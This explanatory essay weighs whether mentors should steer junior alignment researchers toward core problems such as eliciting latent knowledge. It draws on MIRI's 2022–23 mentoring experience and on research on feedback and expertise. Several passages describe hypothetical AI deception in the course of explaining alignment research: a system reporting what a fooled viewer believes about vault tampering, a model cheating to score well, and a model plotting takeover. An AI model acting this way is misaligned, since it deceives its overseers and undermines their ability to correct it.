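# The costs of steering junior researchers toward the hardest alignment problems

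## Why some mentors send newcomers to the hardest problems

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Many newcomers learn the work as apprentices to a mentor, usually an established researcher at an AI company or a nonprofit, who proposes or approves a project, meets with them about once a week and comments on the results. Many mentors choose a first project that a beginner can finish. Others steer the beginner toward a core problem, meaning one they think easier work doesn't address and somebody must solve before highly capable AI can be safe.

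In an invented but ordinary case, a recent mathematics graduate with no research experience has won a place on a fellowship, a paid and mentored programme that brings newcomers into AI safety. MATS (2026), an educational nonprofit, advertised a ten-week fellowship for autumn 2026 that paid $5,000 a month and provided housing, meals and a computing budget. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* (2026), fellows could expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. They traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at a closing symposium, which leaves about five weeks between the two. The mentor determines how much say a fellow has over the topic. In that programme, the mentors of one project group set the direction themselves, while a biosecurity mentor left the choice open.

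The graduate's mentor offers her two projects. Both concern the same problem, and she could finish only one of them.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor that forecasts what the vault's camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge the forecast footage, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to footage they like. But some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or disable the camera and feed it an old picture, and the footage would look just as good. A predictor that forecasts such footage correctly must represent the tampering somewhere, because the tampering produces the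 footage. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the system to report the tampering when someone asks whether the diamond is still there.

Christiano and colleagues explain why the obvious method, training the system on easy cases where people know the right answer, may not make it honest on hard ones. Two different question-answerers would get every easy case right, so the training score cannot distinguish them. One translates what the predictor has represented into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the footage fools the person. If the human answers used in training contain mistakes, the second question-answerer scores higher because it reproduces them.

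The graduate's finishable project is a toy version of this. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a small grid world with pushable rocks, a diamond on a pressure plate and two cameras that report only the colour of what is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. The graduate would train a model to predict the sensor readings, then build a detector to distinguish runs in which the diamond stayed put from runs in which a diamond-coloured object replaced it. She can check every attempt against the true state of the grid. ARC expects such toy versions to be easy instances of the problem, though solving them with its preferred method, which looks for a change in the mechanism behind a prediction, would take real work.

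She could also work with "model organisms", AI models that researchers train to show an unwanted trait so that they can study it. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is one example. Earlier teams tested their elicitation techniques on models that weren't built to resist them, and this paper aims to provide models that are. Projects like these are tractable, meaning that the person doing them can make progress with known methods in the time available. They also tend to produce legible output, such as a paper, proof, codebase or write-up that someone outside the project can recognise and judge.

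Her other option is to work on the problem as Christiano and colleagues posed it, which is to find a training method that yields honest answers even in the worst case anyone can construct. They suggest a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. A beginner can start playing on the first morning, but the game doesn't give her a first concrete question or method for making progress on the problem. When the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to try in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the breaker could describe a failure for every method the group had thought of.

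### The case for steering her to the core

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment theory, reviewed about a dozen research plans and asked whether each would address the hard part of the problem if it worked as well as its proponents hoped. Soares calls the hard part the "sharp left turn". He predicts that at some point a system's abilities will begin to generalise far beyond its training, but the good behaviour that training produced will not. He compares this to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced a species intelligent enough to invent birth control.

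Most of the plans failed the test because they assumed the difficulty away or tried to avoid it. A few passed, including John Wentworth's search for a format that concepts might share even across very different minds. Soares doubted that Wentworth's idea was right but still applauded it, because success would solve a large piece of the problem.

Soares's impression was that most newcomers end up on research whose stated goals barely overlap with the hard part of alignment, and he forecast "death by problem not assailed". He repeatedly praises the people involved and endorses some of the easier work, particularly interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). He thinks the hard part is normally hard, not extraordinarily hard, and that hardly anyone is trying to solve it. One agenda that he expects to fail gives him little hope, but a hundred fairly independent ones, pursued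 by two hundred people, would start to give him some.

That last step matters a good deal for the graduate, because a hundred long shots can be an excellent bet for the world even if nearly all of the two hundred people end up with nothing. Soares's argument supports making the attempts, but it does not show who should make them, or why it should be people in their first year of research.

To justify sending newcomers to the hardest problems, a mentor must also assume that a junior who starts on easy work will never leave it. *AFFINE a retrospective*, written by the organisers of a month-long residential seminar in Czechia, argues that funding and status go to legible work and that most training programmes expect results within months, so newcomers who might have done foundational work drift to sub-problems that are easier to reach and matter less. Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment*,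 calls the field-wide version of this streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his keys where the light is. AFFINE offered thirty places for spring 2026 and aimed to give promising newcomers a deep understanding of large pieces of the problem. Participants kept trying to produce things anyway, and the organisers eventually told everyone to avoid empirical work and anything on which they could make significant headway in a month.

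Their second, newer argument is that AI systems are improving fastest at well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer, so a person who trains only on such problems is learning what machines will soon do better. They think the ability to find the right question will stay scarce. This is a serious argument against the grid-world project, though it assumes that a beginner can learn to find good questions without first answering some ordinary ones.

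The evidence for the "never leave" premise is thin. Soares calls his picture of newcomers subjective and perhaps unfair. The AFFINE organisers report that participants rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of the problem at 8.6 out of 10, which shows that they valued the month but not what they would have done after a more conventional start.

### Whether there is a core

Some senior researchers doubt that the field faces a hard part of the kind Soares describes. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in a December 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he knows of no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He finds it plausible enough to spend a career on preventing it, but he thinks the usual arguments have holes if taken as forecasts. Developers might accidentally reward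 a model for deceiving them, but they train on tasks that last a week or perhaps a month, so the natural prediction is a model that cheats to get a good score at the end of the task. A model that plots to take over the world needs far longer-range goals, and Shah sees no reason to expect those as the normal result.

Shah also expects that many of the underlying difficulties, such as supervising a system whose reasoning people struggle to follow, will show up early enough for researchers to study them and improve their methods by trial and error. His own team is short of people who will take an obviously useful safety measure and get it working inside a very complicated product. If Shah is right, the graduate should choose the experiment, and perhaps do some software engineering afterward.

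Shah and Soares disagree about how much warning the world will get. Soares wrote that his view predicts little more advance evidence than people already had in 2022, so waiting for current methods to fail visibly is a mistake. Shah expects useful evidence to keep arriving. The good behaviour of today's models does not settle the disagreement, as Shah acknowledges. He counts success on current systems as weak evidence about superhuman ones, and accepts that safety methods will have to carry over to systems powerful enough to seize control.

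Reporting from early 2026 shows the same split across the field. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, has cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to the article, though, the hardest problem "remains untouched". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, describes the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because the models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research agree that the real test will come when models are. By June, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, had told Reed (2026) that he expects a "phase shift" at that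 point, and that none of the companies' data comes from after it.

These statements support sending newcomers to the hardest problems less than they seem to. Leike and Hubinger think the hardest part is still ahead, but both value improving safety methods step by step on existing models. Irving wants far more theory, but his new organisation plans to combine it with scaled-down experiments and to hire excellent mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to work on it. Someone can believe the core problem is unsolved and still think a beginner should approach it through experiments, or later.

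People who believe alignment has a core problem also disagree about what it is. ARC regards eliciting latent knowledge as central to alignment. Soares applied his test to that plan and judged that it failed. He argued that once the guarded system starts inventing its own concepts, the part that answers questions will either lose track of them or need to be so capable that someone must keep it honest too. So the graduate could give up her grid world for the vault problem on one mentor's advice, then hear from another that she is still working on what is easy to study rather than on the core problem.

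### What "intractable" can mean

Much of the quarrel over steering comes from a single word doing three jobs.

A problem may be intractable for anyone, but proof of this is rare and usually covers only part of the problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) showed that training which selects an agent only for how well it performs can never guarantee an honest one, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The guarantee fails if the evaluator would make a mistake on some case outside training, because the agent may have learned to predict the evaluator's verdict, just as the imitator in the vault learned to predict human belief. The theorem does not cover methods that draw feedback from a model's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as further research, and it does not estimate how often ordinary training would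 produce an honest agent anyway. It is also a publishable result about a core problem, so a researcher whose approach fails can still contribute something if they have the skill to prove that it cannot work.

A problem may instead be intractable for this person now. The graduate knows some mathematics but has never formalised a vague question or abandoned a bad approach in time. A researcher with ten years' practice might see an opening that she would miss. Training can change this, so it matters a lot whether early work on the core provides any.

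The problem may also be intractable within the programme. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center then spent much of 2022 trying to work out what it means to "explain" a model's behaviour, a preliminary to its main plan, without finishing. A later step, finding such explanations, had a good chance of being impossible. If specialists could not finish a preliminary step in that time, even a gifted fellow should not expect to settle much in ten weeks.

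When Soares calls the hard part normally hard, he means that it is tractable for at least some people. A mentor who repeats this to the graduate has not addressed whether she has the skills or the time to make progress in her ten weeks. Conversely, a sceptic who observes that no fellow could solve the vault problem by December has not shown that nobody should try.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who advocates core work, warns in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* that researchers will probably have to make some sacrifices. A junior researcher, meaning someone with at most about two years' experience who still works under a mentor, faces five risks. She may be stuck for months without making progress. She may not develop basic research skills, because she seldom learns whether anything she tried has worked. She may finish with little that an outsider can recognise or judge,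 which can weaken her applications for jobs, grants or a doctorate. She may also come to despair of her own ability or of anyone's chance of solving the problem in time.

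## How a mentee gets stuck: a year on a core problem at MIRI

Suppose the graduate chooses the vault problem. Her first idea is to penalise the system whenever two of its answers about the vault contradict each other. By evening she realises this won't work, because a system that reports whatever a fooled viewer would believe can be consistent. She then tries a simpler version, in which the AI thinks in a few concepts she chose herself, and makes some progress. Her mentor points out that the original problem is hard largely because nobody knows the AI's concepts, so she drops that version too. After three weeks, she still has no foothold, meaning a first concrete question or method that lets the work begin.

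If her grid-world detector had failed, she could have looked for what the runs it got wrong had in common. On this problem, she has a counterexample to one idea, which is little help with the next, and her mentor's judgment, which she can't check herself. When she gives up on an approach because she isn't making progress, she can't tell whether the approach was hopeless or whether someone with more practice would have succeeded.

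Thomas Kwa spent a year in roughly this position at MIRI. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, two interviewers question him and his teammates about it. He says this kind of research needs an approach that is both tractable and relevant, and that work lacking either quality is useless. His team abandoned directions several times because they were intractable or irrelevant, and he felt they learned very little each time.

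### Carol's retreat

John Wentworth describes a different failure, in which the newcomer barely works on the hard problem long enough to get stuck. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he imagines Carol, who is working on the same problem as the graduate. She notices that sensor tampering can hide a failure completely, which corrupts the training signal and prevents anyone from improving a method by watching it fail. She briefly wonders whether one could do without accurate sensor feedback, which Wentworth counts as her first thought about the real problem. Within seconds she sees no way to start, flinches, and turns back to something easier.

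Carol finds her reasons afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and claim that the problem is impossible without it. She may say that partial progress is still useful, or that her work is meant for near-term AIs, which will then solve the harder problem themselves. Wentworth thinks she most often gives no reason, because the people around her treat the work as useful and she never asks whether it is.

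A mentor who thinks his mentee is a Carol will try to keep her facing the problem for longer. That would be bad for the graduate, who has already faced it for three weeks and needs something to do.

Wentworth bases his case for the reflex mostly on his impression of the newcomers he talks to. For the first of Carol's excuses, he also cites an exercise that Raemon, one of Kwa's interviewers, ran and describes in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*. Raemon asked three junior alignment researchers, one at a time, to solve a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* by writing a complete plan before making a move. Each decided the level was impossible unless some doubtful guess about the rules was true, then gave that guess about a 70% chance. Each was wrong three times in a row. They gave eight of the nine guesses a 70% chance and the other 60%. If those odds were right and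 the guesses were independent, all nine would fail about once in 38,000 tries.

So people do talk themselves into convenient assumptions, but these three kept working on the hard level, whereas Carol leaves her hard problem. When Raemon repeated the exercise with a group that included more experienced people, one of them made a correct plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success. Raemon warns that a puzzle is a poor stand-in for research because its designer made it solvable and deliberately misleading, and the player can clearly tell when they have won.

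The flinching model is also hard to test. Wentworth holds that someone who is flinching will always find a rationalisation, so almost any reason for choosing easier work can count as a symptom. LessWrong reviews of his post include a complaint about armchair psychologising, an argument that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation, and a favourable verdict that singles out the flinching model as insightful. Raemon's worry in *Exercise* is milder. He suspects that newcomers drift toward interpretability or evals (tests of what AI models can do and tend to do) because that work at least lets them learn whether what they tried worked, and adjust. That can be a good reason to choose it.

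Wentworth thinks that people can see how to make progress on the core problems only if they have roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. His own attempts at training others convinced him that nothing replaces years of technical study, so he does not conclude that mentors should push harder. On his account, the graduate might give up on the vault problem, and she probably wouldn't see how to make progress if she kept working on it.

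### The team that stayed

The MIRI team stayed on a core problem from September 2022 to September 2023. It began with Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Nate Soares mentored them loosely. Barnett had a master's degree in physics. According to Kwa, none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience, and many had only done the MATS programme.

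They had taken on the problem willingly. In a comment that Bird Concept and colleagues added to the dialogue, Soares recalls that Hebbar suggested he mentor Hebbar "and some of my friends". Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his attention, so they settled for occasional attention and gave it what he calls a "sad/grudging shot". Kwa joined because he was impressed with Hebbar and saw a small chance that Hebbar's collaboration with Soares would be a very large success. Their year is therefore better evidence about what happens to juniors once they are on a core problem than about mentors who talk people into one.

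The nominal aim was to characterise the sharp left turn, the point at which Soares expects a system's abilities to outrun its good behaviour. Barnett remembers that they began by asking how various alignment plans would fail, and thought of eventually writing a counterpart to an influential paper on how trained systems can acquire goals of their own. Then they tried to understand how Soares saw the problem. By the end they were looking for basic insights into idealised consequentialist cognition, meaning reasoning that chooses actions for their expected results. Soares later seemed to think this had been the goal from the start. Barnett doesn't remember it that way, and thinks they would have chosen better projects early on if they had known this was the goal.

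Kwa says that for most of the time, the team would examine a problem or an angle, realise it was intractable or wasn't what they really wanted, and abandon it after a few days to a few months.

### Deconfusion

This work required deconfusion, the skill of turning a vague puzzle into a question precise enough to work on. In *2018 Update*, a strategy post for MIRI, Nate Soares (2018) describes it as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". In his example, a child hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, subtracts infinity from both sides, and seems to show that 8 equals zero. Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too. Georg Cantor and others later worked out better concepts, which a twenty-year-old student can now learn without being nearly as good a mathematician as Cantor.

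Soares thinks alignment still lacks clear basic concepts, as the study of infinity did before Cantor. He says he has to watch himself for nonsense when he explains what "optimization" means, or what it means to "aim" a system at a task. Developers may not need those concepts to build a very capable AI, since evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, but they would need them to control what the AI pursues. MIRI counts logical induction among its successes. It is a mathematical account of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

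The same post contains a warning for mentors, though Soares didn't write it as one. He says that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only with a rather unusual kind of mathematician. New hires also had to match the institute extremely closely in research taste, meaning their judgment on open-ended choices such as which problem to take and when to drop it. In 2018 he hoped that newer, more software-based directions would be easier to divide among researchers, partly because they seemed to offer more "guideposts" than the older theory. The team that started in 2022 ended up working on theory again.

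Kwa says the method Soares taught had two steps. The researcher first finds two intuitions in tension, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible. She then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the tension goes away. Kwa had heard of something similar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley that studied how a machine could infer what people want from what they do. Theorems showed that behaviour alone can't settle a person's preferences, yet anyone who watches a demonstration gets a good idea of them. That group soon moved on to ordinary theory and experiments, but Kwa says his own team never reached that stage.

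He came to feel fairly competent at the second step, which he thinks is basically normal research, but he couldn't do the first. One practice problem concerned free will. Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. He feels that swerving was an option, but in a deterministic universe it never was. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could". He later explained that once you define one "could" for the feeling of having an option and another for what physics will produce, both intuitions are true and there is nothing left to investigate. A researcher instead has to hold on to both intuitions long enough to find the assumptions behind them, and Kwa didn't know how to get into that frame of mind. When teammates tried to share their intuitions, he found them either dumb or inscrutable.

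Gillen had more luck, and he gave Bird Concept and colleagues an example he considers typical. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that learns more about the world without changing what its goal means. He started with an agent that modeled the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and how they depend on one another. Such an agent can, at least sometimes, replace part of the diagram with a more detailed version without changing its goal. Barnett pointed out that the agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. They worked through some examples and changed the model until it seemed able to, then found that the agent had to model its own future planning. They fixed that too, looked for new faults, and repeated the process.

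This led them directly to questions that MIRI researchers had studied years earlier, including the ones behind logical induction. They had found nothing that was new to others, and many faults remained. But Gillen now understood why the earlier work existed, because he had run into the need for it himself. The hard part was making a model concrete enough to show its faults, which tended to look small and fixable until he had a tiny version he could work through on paper. He thinks it would have helped to arrive with more toy models.

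Hebbar didn't feel short of concrete problems either. He says he is more comfortable than Kwa with questions that have a "spirit" but no formal statement. He adds that one person can understand such a question well enough to work on it and still be unable to pass that understanding on. This complicates teaching the work by apprenticeship. Cantor's finished concepts can go into a textbook, but a mentor who has only the spirit of a problem may have no way to convey it to his mentee.

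### Twenty hours, then five weeks

The team talked to Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Assuming a five-day week, that averages about three hours and twenty minutes a week. A participant in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience* (2023), a collection of comments on the dialogue, says Soares spent over 200 hours talking with the team. Over a year, that averages nearly four hours a week.

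That is well above the weekly hour that MATS fellows can count on. In MATS's Summer 2026 programme, the agent foundations group offered an hour alone with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed reasoning systems are and how people could trust them. The Alignment Research Center offered at least an hour and said that two or three were not uncommon. Soares's hours went to a team of three to six people, so each person got less than the total suggests, but the team was still not badly short of hours.

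Kwa had few chances to get feedback from Soares. They met for a week at a time, with five weeks between, so Kwa could spend all five on a direction that Soares might have rejected in ten minutes. On that schedule, the graduate would see her mentor during one or two of her ten weeks. Meeting for an hour every week would give her ten chances to hear that she had gone wrong, and would take half as much of her mentor's time as one MIRI week. Kwa would have preferred short weekly meetings, but Soares said he would find them more draining. They also used a text channel between visits but found it less useful.

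Barnett thinks the team often lost several months to work that Soares didn't see as promising. Kwa gives a painful example. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, he asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction, and they came up with a couple of projects. One was to get a system with readable inner workings to solve Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense can settle what a pronoun refers to. The other was to understand how neural networks carry out style transfer, such as redrawing a photograph in a painter's style. Kwa gave both projects some of his time over the next few months but made little headway, so he asked Soares what to do. Soares explained that he had never been very excited about either project and had only meant that they might not be totally useless if Kwa was keen.

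Soares's account of the exchange differs in tone but not much in substance. He recalls Kwa repeatedly asking how he could learn these abstract skills by studying a small language model. Soares kept replying that he didn't see how, but that Kwa should try it if he felt he had something to learn. He was partly trying to convey a habit of following one's own curiosity and learning from the result. He says that if he had seen a way to solve alignment with experiments on a small model, he would have been doing them. Kwa turned to his two projects after a long time on the main problem, and with what he took to be his mentor's approval, though Wentworth might call them a flinch.

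### Secrecy

MIRI had kept its research private by default since 2018. Soares told the team little about his detailed models of how minds work because he thought they were close to insights that would make AI more capable. According to Kwa, the reasoning was that the team could do good work without the models if its members were good at research, and that their chance of success was too low to justify the risk of telling them.

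Anything Soares did tell them had to stay inside the project unless he approved sharing it. They could share their own ideas at their discretion, but they were there to absorb his way of thinking, so it was hard to tell which ideas were their own. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights it came from. Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing at all. Soares later said he had meant them to follow Hebbar's judgment about privacy rather than his, and that perhaps not everyone had been told this.

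The fear was that a useful mindset would spread from the team to other alignment researchers and from them to the AI companies. One team member later gave very rough odds of 15% that the mindset was useful, and of 15% that it would spread if the team was careful, or 50% if the team talked to lots of people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 2% and 8%. Earlier, the same person would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which gives 7% to 23%. For a team with a small chance of a breakthrough, a risk of that size could make the project do more harm than good.

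The rules also limited the criticism the team heard. Late in the project they talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main one was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for the team to expect easy discoveries. Kwa now thinks they should have shared more, since people who are stuck have few dangerous secrets and a lot to gain from advice. Gillen found the rules basically reasonable.

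### What they made of the year

All of the six members except Lucassen and Larsen speak in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output and found the process frustrating. He went part-time around March, when he realised the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems, though he did learn to think more concretely about cognition. Gillen's experience was strongly positive. He learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, but he also calls the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment.

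Barnett places himself between the two. He is disappointed by the lack of progress, but he can now predict where Soares would expect an alignment proposal to break, and he feels much less like an idiot when he thinks about alignment. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, Barnett says that Soares hadn't really signed up to be a mentor, and that he himself would probably still join knowing how it went. Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he had started on at the end of June, and he says it definitely wouldn't have happened without Soares.

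None of them claims an important result. They differ mainly over how much they learned, and I don't think temperament explains all of that difference, because it matches the dates fairly well.

Barnett noticed a change around June 2023, when the team finally understood what Soares wanted from them and began to learn specific research methods. Gillen, who had arrived the month before, most values the mentoring of the last few months, when Soares looked at their research and pointed out where it was going wrong. Hebbar's promising direction dates from the same weeks. Kwa, the least happy of the four, had done his months of full-time work before any of this happened. He also warns that the whole field gained concrete research directions that year, so he can't credit the project with everything he now understands.

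### Whether early deconfusion deserves the effort

Kwa came to doubt that the early stage of deconfusion is worth a lot of resources. Neuroscientists had told him that a way to measure individual neurons would do more for their field than any theoretical breakthrough, and AI researchers can already measure every artificial neuron. He also pointed to John von Neumann, who reasoned in the 1940s and 1950s that heredity must work digitally but got no further. It took crystallography to reveal the structure of DNA, and Kwa suspected that researchers would likewise come to understand intelligence through data.

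A reader trained in neuroscience replied that neuroscientists have collected ever finer data for a century and still understand very little, because without a theory nobody knows which facts to collect. The reader had once tried to find out how uniform the cortex is in the algorithms it runs. The literature on the cortex's structure was huge, but almost none of it helped, since nobody knew how structure relates to function. The DNA story also left out Erwin Schrödinger, who argued in 1944 that the hereditary molecule must be stable, like a crystal, but must not repeat itself, or it couldn't carry much information. The discoverers of DNA's structure credited him with guiding their search.

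Kwa marked in the dialogue that the reply had changed his mind about a related example, the discovery of relativity, and had added important context on DNA. He agreed that theory guides experiment early in a field's development, but remained unsure what this implies for AI.

The reply gives a good reason for somebody to do this work, but a much weaker one for giving it to beginners. Schrödinger already had a Nobel Prize when he wrote about the crystal. The reader also mentions that Charles Darwin needed more than a year to get from selection by breeders to selection in nature. That one conceptual step took him about as long as the whole MIRI project, and much longer than the graduate's ten weeks.

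### The problem, the mentor and the missing comparison

Much of what went wrong at MIRI had little to do with core problems themselves. Another mentor could have met the team every week, told them plainly which projects he believed in, and shared more of what he knew. The team might also have found it easier to disagree with him. Kwa says that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, and that the team learned to object less. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*, Soares says that the conversations caused him despair, rather than the frustration that other people had complained of. MIRI's research manager later reported in the same discussion that Soares no longer managed any staff directly, and that anyone who wanted to work under him would first see accounts from people who had.

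Gillen guesses that communication problems slowed the project by a factor of about two. If he is right, better communication might have moved the June turning point up to around February. That would have helped everyone learn, but it's not clear that it would have produced a result, since the good months didn't produce one.

Inexperience is harder to separate from the difficulty of the problem, because each makes the other worse. Kwa says he now believes "in my heart" that general research experience is real, and he would want a few years of it before trying anything similar. Gillen agrees that more experience would have helped, but says that is always true. Neither thinks the team should have worked without Soares. Kwa says that without him, nothing would have set them apart from other junior researchers, who are very unlikely to succeed in an area this hard.

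Of the mentee's problems, the difficulty of finding a question that was both tractable and relevant is the most likely to recur under a different mentor. It persisted after June, when the mentoring had improved. Gillen says that even then, most of the time wasn't spent solving concrete problems, and most directions led nowhere useful. Secrecy and long gaps between meetings can't fully explain this.

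We don't know how much of it a tractable project would have spared them, because no similar group of six spent a year on one. Ordinary research has plenty of dead ends too. Leo Gao, in *leogao's Shortform*, tells newcomers to expect a lot of work that contributes nothing to the final paper. He also considers it normal to be philosophically confused about what to do and to work it out only about halfway through a project. By Barnett's account, the MIRI team reached that point in June, with three months left.

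## Which skills fail to develop when feedback is rare

A newcomer who is stuck may still be learning, but what she learns depends on her feedback loops, the cycles of trying something, finding out whether it worked, and adjusting. Some loops take minutes and others take years, so she can get good at one part of research while learning almost nothing about another.

The graduate would meet the whole range of feedback delays on her grid-world project. If she makes a coding mistake, the program may crash within a minute. If her detector misses half the thefts, she knows by the afternoon. Finding out whether she has read a result correctly takes longer. A high score may only mean that the detector is responding to something irrelevant that happens to accompany theft, which she might need two more days of tests to discover. She learns whether her write-up is clear when somebody outside the project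 tries to follow it, perhaps a week or two later. It could take months to learn whether the project was worth choosing, and if she drops it, she may never know whether she did so too early.

### Learning taste from examples

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than twenty papers, explained in 2025 why some of these skills develop slowly. He thinks research taste is mostly learned, much as a neural network learns, by starting out poor and improving with many varied examples. He uses "taste" to mean every judgment in a project that has no obvious right answer, including which odd result to chase and whether an experiment will convince anyone. Researchers get feedback on the design of an experiment or their reading of a plot within minutes to days, but feedback on their choice of problem takes months or years, so beginners get very few examples to learn from.

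Nanda therefore tells beginners to practise the fast skills first and rely on others for the slow ones, for instance by taking a problem from a mentor or extending a published paper. He recommends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, with at least an hour after each one to work out what went wrong. Then they can gradually move to sprints of one or two weeks and choose projects more carefully. He says that early on, they may learn faster from projects with intermediate guesses they can test than from moonshots with year-long feedback loops.

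A good mentor can shorten slow feedback loops. Nanda suggests that mentees predict their mentor's answer before asking a question, then find out why if they were wrong. This gives them an example to learn from within an hour, when they might otherwise have needed a failed project to get one.

Nanda's evidence is his own experience as a researcher and mentor, and he works in a field he recommends partly because its feedback loops are short. No study seems to compare the skills of alignment trainees who started on different kinds of project.

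### Twelve weeks of each

If the graduate's fellowship lasts twelve weeks instead of ten, on Nanda's schedule she might spend four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, finishing four to twenty, and then eight weeks on sprints, finishing four to eight more. That makes eight to twenty-eight completed attempts. Many would fail, but each would end with a result that she had to explain.

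In her first three weeks on the vault problem, she abandoned two ideas. At that pace, she would abandon eight in twelve weeks without completing an attempt at the problem itself.

| Skill | Usual wait for feedback | Twelve weeks of short projects | Twelve weeks on the vault problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a test or trying a proof | Minutes to days | Practice on most days | Some, whenever an idea is precise enough to break |
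| Reading a result | Hours to days | 8 to 28 results to explain | Counterexamples, but no data |
| Writing up | Days to weeks | 4 to 8 write-ups, from the sprints | Perhaps one, at the end |
| Choosing a problem | Weeks for a small one, years for a large one | 4 to 8 small choices | None, since her mentor chose it |
| Knowing when to stop | Weeks to never | Many decisions, some of which she can check | About eight decisions, none of which she can check |

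These numbers come from an invented case and slightly overstate the benefits of short projects. Nanda tells beginners to set aside writing up and problem choice during the throwaway stage, so even on his schedule the graduate gets only a handful of examples of each. Four to eight small choices won't give anyone good taste, but they are a start, and she wouldn't make any on the vault problem.

The gap may be growing. Nanda noticed a striking improvement in his MATS mentees over about six months and credited a good part of it to better AI coding tools. Those tools speed up the feedback loops that were already fast, but the graduate still waits just as long to find out whether she chose a good problem.

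The table leaves out choosing subproblems, a skill that may matter more than any it lists. *How To Choose A Subproblem* describes young researchers who won olympiad medals and aced every class at MIT, but have never worked on a problem that took more than ten hours. They could quickly solve 400 one-hour problems, but they struggle with a single 400-hour problem, which is about ten weeks of full-time work. They need to learn to separate a 20-hour problem from the large one, and then divide that into one-hour problems. Doing this well takes both practice and information about the particular problem. On the grid world, the graduate could pick "train a model to predict the sensors" on the first day and know within a week whether the piece was a sensible size. On the vault problem, she has spent three weeks without finding any such piece.

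An easier project doesn't guarantee that a junior researcher will use the feedback available. In *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, an empirical researcher recalls spending a month on neural networks with a tree-like structure, assuming that language must be tree-shaped too. New researchers often feel that ideas are scarcer than they are, so they keep polishing their first one instead of testing it. A mentor can fix that by telling the mentee to run the test this afternoon, but on the vault problem there may be no test to run.

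### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have studied a more general version of Nanda's claim. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts whose intuition is often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

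They concluded that expertise requires valid cues, meaning signs that help predict what happens next, and enough opportunity to learn them. A fire commander can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse, but a trader probably can't learn to predict a particular share price from public information, because the price already reflects it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

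Abstract work can meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review that found genuine expertise among mathematicians and physicists, as well as livestock judges and test pilots. Mathematicians can check proofs, and over the years they see plenty of problems solved. On the vault problem, the graduate can check a counterexample, sometimes within hours, so she may well get good at breaking proposals, but she has no successful ones to compare them with. She could predict failure every time and always be right without knowing anything about what makes an approach promising.

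Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill in some parts of a job but not others, and they think it is the rule in most professions. An auditor who is very good with accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Similarly, a mentee might become an excellent critic of alignment plans but remain a poor judge of which problem to take up next.

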